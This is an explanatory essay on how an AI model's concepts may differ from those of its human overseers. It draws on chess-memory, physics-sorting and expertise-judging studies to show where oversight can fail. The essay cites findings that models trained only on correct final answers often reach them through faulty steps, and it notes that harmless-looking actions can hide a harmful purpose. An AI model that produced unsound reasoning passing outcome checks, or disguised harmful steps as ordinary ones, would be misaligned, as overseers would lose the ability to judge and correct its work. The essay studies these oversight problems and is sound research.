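# When an AI model's concepts differ from those of the people who oversee it

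## What a chunk is, and why it matters for oversight

People who know a subject well perceive it in larger units than people who don't. In a middlegame chess position with about 25 pieces, a beginner sees each piece separately, while a master sees a few familiar formations, such as a chain of pawns, a castled king behind its defenders, and two rooks guarding each other. If the master explains a move in terms of these formations, the beginner can confirm that every piece stands where the master says it does and still not know whether the move is good.

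AI models are increasingly in the position of the chess master. They play chess and Go far better than any person, and they write mathematical proofs that few people can follow. People still have to decide whether to accept what the models produce and, during training, which behaviour to reward. If a model divides its material into units that those people do not perceive, they are in the position of the beginner, except that there may be no human master they can ask.

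### The terms

A *chunk* is a familiar pattern in long-term memory that a person recognises and handles as one item. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the contents. Over three quarters of the chunks used by the master they studied belonged to three stock types of formation. The word is now used in several fields, and in *What's in a Name?*, Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) complain that researchers often mix up its meanings. The most important distinction here is between deliberate and automatic chunking. Someone who has to memorise the binary string 0000011110010011 can deliberately convert it to 1939 and remember the year the Second World War began, and can explain the trick to anyone. Automatic chunks build up unnoticed through practice, and psychologists have to infer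 them from indirect signs such as pauses and eye movements. A chess master's chunks are automatic, so the master cannot simply give a beginner a list of them.

*Concept* is the wider term, and it applies to machines as well as people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition meant to fit AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and minimal, with irrelevant information removed. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds. The researchers test for a concept by trying to transfer it to another agent and checking whether that agent then does better at the task. A concept, then, is a unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps with some task.

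An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents some domain. One agent might represent a room as atoms, another as tables and chairs. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a single agent can have several ontologies at once, as people do. An *ontology mismatch* exists when a model's concepts have no simple counterpart among its overseers' concepts, or the reverse. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suppose that some correct translation between the two ontologies exists, but that it may be very complicated and people may have no reliable way to recognise it.

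An *overseer* is a person who must judge whether a model's output or reasoning is acceptable, either in training or in use. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes oversight during use as watching a running system, catching malfunctions, and flagging wrong or discriminatory outputs. It notes that overseers may have learned to detect AI failures without being experts in the task itself. Such overseers would lack many of the units that human specialists use, as well as any that only the model has.

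Overseers can judge a model's work in two broad ways. *Outcome checking* means judging a result by a test that does not require understanding how the model reached it, such as whether a program passes its tests or a chess game ends in a win. *Process evaluation* means judging the steps of the reasoning. The main advantage of outcome checking is that overseers do not need to share the model's concepts, but it requires a trustworthy test and can miss bad reasoning that happens to produce a good result.

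Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often language models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They trained models on grade-school arithmetic problems, some using only the correctness of the final number and others using human-written solutions or human verdicts on individual steps. The two approaches gave similar rates of wrong answers. But among solutions with the right final answer, a model trained only on final-answer correctness made at least one faulty step in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for a model trained on human solutions and step-by-step verdicts. These figures are rough because they depend on how many human raters must object to a step for it to count as faulty. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must object, and 22.8% if one is enough.

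That disagreement is striking because the raters had a reference solution and already knew every concept in the problems, which is close to ideal for process evaluation. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that it is still unknown whether success with this kind of supervision in mathematics carries over to fields such as medicine or law, where reasoning is less likely to follow clear steps. Missing concepts aren't at issue in either case, since a doctor reviewing another doctor's diagnosis shares most of the concepts behind it.

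### How a network comes to have concepts nobody chose

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The training procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Because the error is measured only at the output, nobody specifies what the middle of the network should compute.

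Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) reported in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* that a network's internal units, which belong to neither the input nor the output, came to represent important features of the task. The same holds on a vastly larger scale for today's language models. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), its Claude models develop their own strategies during training, in a form their developers cannot read. The developers do have the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say that a surprising amount of evidence supports it.

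A network may well learn human concepts, since people keep concepts that are useful and training favours whatever reduces error. A language model also learns from text that people wrote. But training does not require a network's concepts to match human ones, and AlphaZero learned without any human games.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* offers a sensible guess that an AI's concepts will differ from ours more in theoretical and specialised fields than for everyday objects. There may be no better way to predict whether people will call something a dog than to use the features they use themselves, so even a very advanced system would probably stay close to the human concept. But people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts of physics since ancient Greece, and a more capable system would presumably continue to do so. The argument is speculative, but it is worrying for oversight, because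 expert and theoretical work is also where people would most like help from a capable model.

### Four ways in which ontologies can differ

The simplest case is a concept that one side has and the other lacks. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that each side has such concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts using principles of sociology that people don't know and that never mention what any individual believes or wants. An overseer who cares about those individuals would find nothing in the forecast to connect to that concern, and would not know what to ask about the principles.

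Two parties can also use the same word for different sets of cases. Researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object to the name. The unit matched human labels reasonably well on a standard collection of sentences, but it could still differ from them systematically elsewhere, and a familiar word encourages people to stop looking for such differences. This may be the most dangerous kind of difference for an overseer, because conversation with the model gives no sign of it until a case falls in one set but not the other.

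Sometimes a model uses the same concepts as its overseers but combines them differently. In one position from the study by Schut and colleagues, most chess players would continue attacking near the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Any strong player can name every part of this plan, but using them in this position is unfamiliar. The researchers conjecture that people acquire habits about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits. An overseer is inclined to reject such a plan despite recognising every part of it.

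Finally, one ontology may divide the material more finely than the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses a running example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The human owner tracks one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The AI might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating from the fine division to the coarse one is fairly easy in principle, since one can find the diamond among the points and check which of the owner's values covers that location. Translation is harder when the overseer has only the fine division and has to work out the coarse units, as the beginner does with the master's formations.

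Real mismatches may not fit these four types. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" ones, where parts of a model's internal computation correspond to nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. Still, the four types call for different remedies. A missing concept has to be taught, while a word with two meanings requires someone to find cases that fit one meaning but not the other.

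### What it costs to unpack an argument

If an argument has five units, each unit has five parts, and each part has five elementary steps, then the argument has 125 steps.

For someone who has the units, the argument is five items long, which is about as much as a person can keep in mind. The psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, give or take one, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts. Researchers still disagree about the nature of the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one school that believes memory has a fixed number of slots and another that believes items share a resource, so each item is remembered less precisely as the number of items grows. On either view, nobody can hold 125 steps in mind with much precision.

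An overseer who lacks the units can hold only four steps of the same argument in mind at once, which is less than one five-step part. The overseer can still check each step, confirming for example that step 63 follows from steps 61 and 62. It is much harder to see what steps 51 to 75 (the third unit) accomplish together, why the argument needs them, or whether step 110 rests entirely on a convenient assumption made at step 12.

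In a formal proof, checking that each step is valid is enough to establish that the conclusion follows, and a computer can do the checking. Checking step by step is less reliable for most of the reasoning that overseers have to judge. Human checkers make mistakes, and a longer list gives them more opportunities. If an overseer judges each item correctly 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging five items without a mistake is about 95%. For 125 items it is about 28%. More seriously, whether a plan or a piece of software is acceptable often depends on its overall purpose. For example, a program that opens a file, reads it, compresses it and sends it over a network is taking ordinary steps, but it could be stealing someone's passwords.

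A short piece of mathematics can become extremely long when its chunks are unpacked. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) analysed Mathlib, the main library of human-built mathematics in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies proofs. Its definitions and theorems build on one another in layers, up to about 300 deep. At any depth, a typical entry is roughly 50 to 120 tokens long (tokens are the words and symbols of the code). If every reference in an entry is replaced with the full text of what it refers to, repeatedly, until only primitive terms remain, the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of depth. One seven-token entry expands to 10<sup>48</sup> primitive terms, and the longest expansion is about 10<sup>104</sup> terms.

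Those numbers overstate the work of checking, because they count a repeated item every time it recurs. Mathlib has fewer than half a million entries, and Lean can check each of them once. A mathematician likewise learns a definition once and then reuses it. An overseer who lacks the units has to work through the same material each time it recurs. Hewitt and colleagues similarly point out that people could manage without the word "house" by describing what they mean each time, but would struggle to say anything complicated about houses.

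*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to mathematics that nested definitions can compress, because they, like people, could not work through a proof of 10<sup>100</sup> steps. If that is right, any model capable of deep reasoning will need compact units of some kind, but not necessarily the ones people use.

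### Three questions for the evidence

How much an overseer should worry about all this depends on the answers to three questions, which are matters of fact.

1. **Do the units differ?** A model's concepts might turn out to be mostly human ones in an unfamiliar format. The overseer would then face a problem of volume and labelling, which is tedious but tractable.
2. **Can someone who lacks the units judge the reasoning?** A chess beginner can spot an illegal move and can see who won. Partial checks of this sort might be enough for many purposes, or they might fail on just the cases where a mistake is expensive.
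3. **Can people learn the units, or can someone translate them?** Chess players become masters through years of practice with human teachers and books. An overseer has less time, and for a concept that only a model has, the model itself may be the only available teacher.

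## Memory and sorting experiments on experts and novices

Psychologists can test whether two people divide the same material into different units by watching how each person remembers it or by asking each to sort it. These methods don't rely on what either person says about the material. The best-known experiments, in chess and physics, show fairly clearly that experts' units differ from novices'.

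### What a chess master remembers after five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess masters choose their moves. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), he found no real difference between stronger and weaker players in how deeply they searched or how many moves they considered. But they did differ on a memory test, in which de Groot showed them a position from an unfamiliar game for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster who saw the board for two to five seconds placed 93% of the pieces correctly. The weakest player in the study, who was still a strong amateur, barely managed half.

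Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur (rated "Class A") and a beginner, and added a way to find where one unit ends and the next begins. In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position on a second board, glancing back at the first as often as necessary, while a video camera recorded every placement. In the memory task, the player saw the position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. If there were mistakes, the experimenters cleared the player's board and allowed another five-second look, repeating this until the player got everything right.

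These are the averages for the first attempt from memory:

| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 pieces | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | about 8 pieces | about 7 | about 4 |
| Quieter puzzle positions | 81% of pieces | 49% | 33% |

Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions because the master had complained that some of the original ones looked "unreasonable" and that others, taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, were hard to make sense of. Once the positions were more like those a master normally studies, the master's score came closer to de Groot's figures.

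The experimenters also scattered the pieces from real positions at random. On these boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory. The master was not remembering particular games either, because the four puzzle positions the master recognised were recalled hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

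### Finding the edges of a chunk

Chase and Simon assumed that a player copying a position picks up one chunk per glance. Players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. When they looked back at the original before placing the next piece, the average gap ranged from 2.8 seconds for the master to 3.5 for the beginner. The memory task has no such glances, so Chase and Simon counted any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

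This rule would be arbitrary if nothing else changed at the two-second mark. To test it, the researchers recorded how each piece was related to the one placed just before it: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession usually had several of these relations. Pieces separated by a long pause were related about as much as two pieces picked at random. The pattern of relations across long pauses correlated at 0.87 with the pattern expected by chance, while the correlation for short pauses was about zero. The short-pause pattern in the memory task also closely matched the pattern for pieces placed after the same glance in the copying task (a correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that long pauses mark real boundaries between chunks, and it doesn't depend on players describing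 their chunks, which masters almost never do.

The master's chunks were larger. In middle-game positions the first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces for the master, 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, about eight per position against five or six for the others. This was hard to reconcile with the theory that everyone has room for about the same number of chunks and experts just fit more into each one.

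However, the relations inside the chunks hardly differed between players. Within a glance, the beginner's pattern of relations had a correlation of 0.95 with the master's. A beginner may therefore see the same kinds of chunks as a master, only smaller.

Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They also identified chunks differently, ignoring timing. Pieces counted as a chunk if someone recalled them together on two attempts, in any order and with no other piece in between. Neighbouring pieces in a chunk had almost as many relations for the non-players (2.66 on average) as for the players (2.81). Some of these relations can be seen without knowing chess, such as two pawns being the same colour and standing side by side.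 When the researchers counted only attacks and defences, the players had about twice as many, 0.47 against 0.23.

Comparing units by their appearance can mislead, because a novice's groups can look much like an expert's and still lack the relations that matter for choosing a move. Players also usually changed the order of the pieces when they recalled a chunk of three or more for a second time, whereas non-players usually kept the same order or reversed it. The players may have remembered an arrangement, and the non-players something more like a list.

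### Corrections to the 1973 results

The study tested only three players, and the master was not playing much chess at the time. Later researchers have confirmed the main result but revised some important details.

Experts keep a small advantage on random boards, although textbooks often say they lose it entirely. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collects 13 comparisons in which players saw random boards for no more than ten seconds. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in all of them except the 1973 experiment. The advantage is roughly one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions, and most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect it reliably. Chunking theory explains that someone who knows a great many patterns will sometimes find one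 on a random board by chance, and computer simulations support this explanation.

The 1973 experiment also seems to have underestimated the size of a master's chunks. Its players handled real pieces, sometimes several at once, so hand size may have limited chunk size. For *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) had 26 players select and place each piece separately with a computer mouse. After allowing for mouse movement time, they found the two-second boundary again. About 80% of the intervals within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with about 1% of those between glances. But the largest chunk that masters recalled from a real position averaged about 17 pieces, whereas the typical figure for the master in 1973 was five. A few players recalled everything they could remember of a position as a single chunk.

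The apparent size of a chunk depends a good deal on how it is measured. *Chunks in expert memory* reports an experiment where the same people used both a physical board and a computer. On the computer, masters' chunks reached 15 pieces, and in most cases players recalled no more than three chunks. In the 1998 experiment, Gobet and Simon also tried defining chunks by relations instead of pauses, counting two successive pieces as part of one chunk if they shared at least two relations. For recall of real positions, the two definitions agreed on 74% of placements. That is enough to show that both definitions pick up something real, but not enough to locate the exact boundaries of chunks. The pause method also failed altogether for a master of the board game Go, whose chunks did not nest neatly or follow a simple sequence.

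A chunk of 17 pieces creates a problem for the original theory, because the same 17 pieces will rarely stand on the same squares in two games. To recognise such patterns directly, a master would need an enormous store of them. Gobet and Simon's answer is the *template*, a large pattern with a fixed core and *slots* for details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the pawns and the castled king, for example, and have slots for the positions of the knights and bishops. The template also links to typical plans and moves. According to the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes only about one. A master can therefore take in most of a board in five seconds by recognising the template and noting a few details.

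Templates also help to explain why players can still remember a position after doing a second task. If they held the position only in short-term memory, the second task should push it out. Gobet describes an experiment by Neil Charness in which players waited 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, with other work to do in some conditions. They recalled only 6 to 8% less. Even looking for the best move in a different chess position did no significant harm. Strong players can also see four or five boards one after another and then remember a fair amount of each. They can manage this if they need to keep only one template per board, but not if they need to keep seven small chunks for each.

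### What rival theories dispute

Psychologists agree that masters know a great deal that beginners don't, but they disagree about what form this knowledge takes. The form affects how easily anyone could pass it on.

Chunking theorists estimate that a master has stored between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, comparable to an educated person's vocabulary, and they hold that each pattern is tied to particular squares. Holding, who proposed a rival theory called SEEK ("search, evaluation, knowledge"), thought chunks were unnecessary. In SEEK, masters remember the gist of a position as a combination of general themes and hold much of their knowledge in words. Holding suggested that about 2,500 patterns would be enough, because one general pattern could apply to either colour and to different parts of the board. If Holding were right, a beginner could learn much of what a master knows from a book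 of manageable length.

The evidence mostly goes against Holding. Players remember a position slightly but reliably less well after someone swaps its left and right sides, which should make no difference if patterns are independent of location. When Pertti Saariluoma swapped two quarters of the board, players' memory for the pieces that had moved became much worse. Masters do not seem to depend much on words either. In one experiment, players did a second task while looking at the board. A verbal task had very little effect on their recall, but a visual and spatial task cut it by more than two thirds.

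Ericsson and Kintsch propose that experts prepare a framework in long-term memory that lets them store new information quickly. A chess player's framework might be a mental board with a place for each of the 64 squares. But such a framework should also work on random boards, and masters who studied a random board for a minute placed only about 17 of its 26 pieces correctly. The theory fits this result better if the framework stores familiar patterns instead of single pieces, but then the patterns account for most of what the theory explains.

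Gobet judges that template theory fits the evidence best. Having helped to develop the theory may have influenced that judgement, but the theory runs as a computer program that makes definite predictions. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested it against another rival, the "constraint attunement hypothesis", which attributes experts' recall to their sensitivity to regularities in their field, without specifying a mental process. They randomised chess positions in several ways and showed them to 36 players. In one condition, stronger players had an advantage that template theory predicted and the rival hypothesis did not.

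Experts may not think only in patterns of pieces on squares. Gong and colleagues recount a dispute over an experiment by Linhares and Brum, in which stronger players were better at matching positions by their abstract relations. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players matched positions this way because they were told to. Linhares and Brum replied that novices could not do it even when instructed. The most sensible reading seems to be Charness's suggestion that skilled players have several ways of representing a position and use whichever suits the task. For oversight, this means that one test may reveal only some of an expert's units.

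People acquire this knowledge slowly, whatever form it takes. Learning 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take only about 110 hours, yet players usually need at least ten years to become masters. They also have to come across the patterns and connect them with plans and moves. Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart. In that time the player's rating rose from about 1,600 to over 2,400. In the second test, the player's chunks were larger and fewer, with shorter pauses between them. The player also considered fewer possible first moves but searched about as much overall as before. This was only one person, but the result agrees with de Groot's finding that masters do not search more than other players.

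### Dividing a game into episodes

People divide up events in time as well as arrangements in space. In further work from 1973, Chase and Simon asked chess players to remember whole sequences of moves. Stronger players remembered more, and the players' errors and pauses suggested that they had grouped the moves into episodes, each organised around a goal.

Saariluoma's experiments show how much this kind of memory depends on familiar material. Players heard the moves of a game, one every two seconds, without seeing the pieces, and then had to say where every piece stood. After 15 moves, masters were almost perfect for real games and for games of random legal moves, but they recalled less than 20% for games of random moves that could break the rules. Random legal moves change the normal starting position only gradually, so familiar patterns remain for a while. By move 25, masters' recall had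 fallen to about 60% for the random legal games but was still close to 90% for real games.

An overseer who cannot group an AI model's actions by their goals may face a difficulty similar to that of the weaker players in the chess experiments. However, those experiments measured only memory, not the players' ability to judge whether moves were good.

### How people sort physics problems

Chess chunks are visible arrangements of pieces, but most of the reasoning that overseers have to judge is about more abstract things. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied more abstract units in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They typed 24 mechanics problems from a standard physics textbook on cards and gave them to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students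 to sort the cards by how they would solve the problems, without solving them.

Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both produced nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again. But the groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven of the eight paired two about blocks on sloping surfaces. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two other problems because the conservation of energy solves both, although the two had no obvious similarity in their wording, in the pictures one might draw of them, or even in the equations one would write down. Chi and colleagues call the objects and terms in a problem its *surface structure*, and the physical law that governs its solution its *deep structure*. The doctoral students also took longer over the first sort (18 minutes, against 12 for the undergraduates),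 perhaps because identifying a physical law takes more work than noticing surface features.

Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that combined the same objects with different laws, because the textbook problems had not been designed to separate these two kinds of similarity. One pair was identical apart from the final question. A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted the new problems entirely by their surface structure. A physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between, grouping the problems by physical law but then splitting the groups by features such as whether a problem involved a spring.

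Two of the new problems were misleadingly worded in terms of energy, but solving them required conservation of momentum. The novice put both in a pile labelled "Conservation of Energy". An expert would use the same label for a different set of problems.

### How well the physics result has held up

*An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) reports that other researchers have used the sorting method in many fields, including clinical psychology, wine tasting and knowledge of dinosaurs. But the original contrast between experts and novices was too sharp.

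Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to about 400 introductory physics students. One of their two problem sets included the only seven of the original 24 problems that had survived. None of the eight undergraduates in 1981 had used categories such as Newton's second law or energy principles. Of the 109 students who sorted the surviving problems, 18% used Newton's second law for at least one of them and 31% used energy principles. Only 19% used sloping surfaces as a category, compared with half of the undergraduates in 1981. One might have expected these 109 students to do worse than the original eight, because their course did not use calculus and the eight had studied physics with calculus.

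Mason and Singh conclude that it is wrong to call all introductory students novices. Their percentages should be read with care because they count the students who used a category, whether or not those students put the right problems in it. As the energy traps show, a student can know the name of a law without knowing when to apply it. Still, the difference from 1981 is too large to ignore, and the eight volunteers that year were unlikely to represent a whole class.

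Some novices use deep structure, and surface features can mislead experts. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) describes a larger study by Veldhuis in which the more advanced novices used a mixture of surface features and deep structure. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to decide whether two problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly made their judgements worse. An overseer may therefore share some of a specialist's units, and a specialist who has the right units may still overlook them when a case looks like something else.

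### What novices do with the same words

Sorting shows that people group problems differently but not what they know about each group, so Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices a series of category names and three minutes to say everything they could about each. For "inclined plane", one novice described in detail the angle, the block's mass and height, and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, explained when each applies, and only then described the slope and the block. The novice knew plenty about sloping surfaces but did not connect that knowledge to a method for solving problems.

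In a final study, two physicists and two novices with top grades in mechanics thought aloud about how they would approach the 20 specially written problems. In one problem, a block of mass *M* falls from a height *X* onto a spring, and the question is how far the spring compresses. After reading only that the block falls from a height, one physicist suspected that the solution would involve energy. The rest of the problem confirmed this, since there is a clear "before" and "after" and nothing dissipates energy in between. The physicist planned to set the energy the falling block loses equal to the energy stored in the spring. If *X* is the height above the spring, *d* the greatest compression, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *k* the stiffness of the spring, this gives *Mg*(*X* + *d*) = ½*kd*².

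A novice noticed gravity and the spring and recalled a formula for each. The block's weight is *Mg*, and the spring pushes back with a force *kd*. Because both formulas contain a force, the novice set them equal and got *d* = *Mg*/*k*. The formulas and the algebra are correct, but this is the compression at which the block could rest on the spring without moving. A falling block is still moving when it reaches that point, and it compresses the spring by more than twice that distance in total before it stops. Someone who checked only the formulas and the algebra could easily approve the wrong answer.

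Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The novices circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did, so they had not simply missed the important ones. The graduate students also mentioned features that the text didn't state, such as the absence of outside forces, which they had to infer from the words.

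Chi and colleagues did not test whether a novice could judge the physicist's solution to the spring problem. A novice who would never have thought of using energy might still follow the written argument, and might even notice a mistake in it.

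## Experiments on judging and explaining across a gap in expertise

A novice who groups physics problems differently from a physicist might still be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. If not, the physicist might explain the problem in terms the novice already understands. Psychologists, sociologists and education researchers have tested both possibilities, though rarely in the same experiment.

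### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues published an experiment on how people judge explanations in a field they don't know. Participants read about a finding in psychology and rated an explanation of it from −3 to +3. Each of the 18 findings had a good explanation, which gave a reason, and a bad one, which only restated the finding. The researchers also wrote a version of each explanation that added an irrelevant neuroscience detail.

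One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge". The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The irrelevant detail was that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

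Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts) preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

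People can notice that an explanation is circular without knowing any neuroscience, but they need some knowledge of it to be confident that the frontal lobe is irrelevant. Novices can therefore partly detect a plain fault in logic, but they are more forgiving of it when the explanation includes material they can't assess.

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that covered 60 experiments and 13,800 people and found that the effect on laypeople was mild. In *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, Farah and Hook found little evidence for the common claim that pictures of brain scans cause the effect, and pointed out that the 2008 experiment had not tested pictures. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) did test them, in four experiments with 385 college students. In the first, neuroscience text raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and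 adding pictures did not raise them further.

Other superficial features make explanations more appealing. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) that people preferred longer explanations, although length does not fully account for the appeal that neuroscience adds. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also like explanations that list more causes, or that give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing.

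Väth and colleagues ran their own online version with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the experts were not reliably better than others at separating good explanations from bad ones, and some rated circular explanations 2 or 3. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap. Ratings depended about as much on which finding was being explained as on the quality of the explanation. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues had found a much wider gap among experts, who gave good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 on average. Expertise seems to protect people from irrelevant jargon, but it is less clear how much it helps them recognise circular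 explanations.

The researchers' classroom data did not fit the usual pattern. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one. The data cover only one of the 18 findings, and the results varied so much from year to year that the pattern did not stabilize until about 400 students had responded.

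All the bad explanations in these experiments had the same fault, which a careful layperson could find. An overseer will often face explanations that are logically sound but depend on a false claim about the subject, and these should be harder to catch. On the other hand, the participants only said how satisfied they were, had nothing at stake, and could not ask questions.

### Learning to talk like a physicist

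Some outsiders learn to ask very good questions. In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins first interviewed physicists who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. From the mid-1990s, he spent about ten years going to most of their conferences and talking physics with them over meals. He could not do the calculations, build the equipment or contribute to papers, but he came to believe that he could make reasonable technical judgements.

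*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) uses the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in the language of a group of specialists without the ability to do their work. People acquire it by spending a long time talking with the specialists. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. Collins and Evans argue that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on interactional expertise, because they often have to judge kinds of work they have never done.

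They illustrate the idea with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that LIGO's four-kilometre arms, a hundred times longer, would provide the rest of the required sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the full-size detector would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether power recycling might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but saw this as a matter of hard work, not a fundamental obstacle.

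An overseer would like to be able to find an unstated assumption in an expert's argument, as Collins did. In a version he wrote for publication, Collins stopped just before his first question and invited readers to guess it. He thought anyone who had understood the earlier chapters should be able to follow Barish's reasoning. If they could not think of a reply, they knew less than the clear explanations in those chapters had made them feel they knew.

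Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an *imitation game*, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins 2016) describes a version in which one physicist set seven questions about gravitational waves, and a second physicist and Collins each answered them. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

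This is impressive, but the task was easier because the rules banned mathematical questions and the organisers removed obvious clues of style from the answers. The game also tested whether Collins could *give* convincing answers, whereas an overseer has to judge someone else's.

A second game, in 2015, tested judging as well. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work and Collins himself each answered eight questions. Several groups of markers then gave every answer between one and four points, depending on how well its writer seemed to know the field. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports these average totals out of 32:

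| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Astronomers' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |

The specialists saw a wide gap between their colleagues' answers and the astronomers'. The two social scientists with no background gave everyone similar marks. Collins concludes that the public are "very easy to fool", but two people are weak evidence for that. The social scientists who knew his work did much better, so even second-hand acquaintance with a field may help. General training in physics was not always enough. When Collins later asked an optical physicist and a particle physicist to mark the answers, one clearly preferred the specialists'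 answers, but the other's marks were close to random.

Collins made a mistake in his own marking. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector would avoid if engineers built it underground. Collins mainly had in mind small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors, which he thought came mostly from moving air, and he was sure that the physicists had this wrong. His answer was ten years out of date. Physicists now thought that the serious changes came from tiny seismic ripples in the ground, but Collins had been spending less time with them and had missed the change. An overseer whose knowledge is out of date may be just as confident in rejecting correct work.

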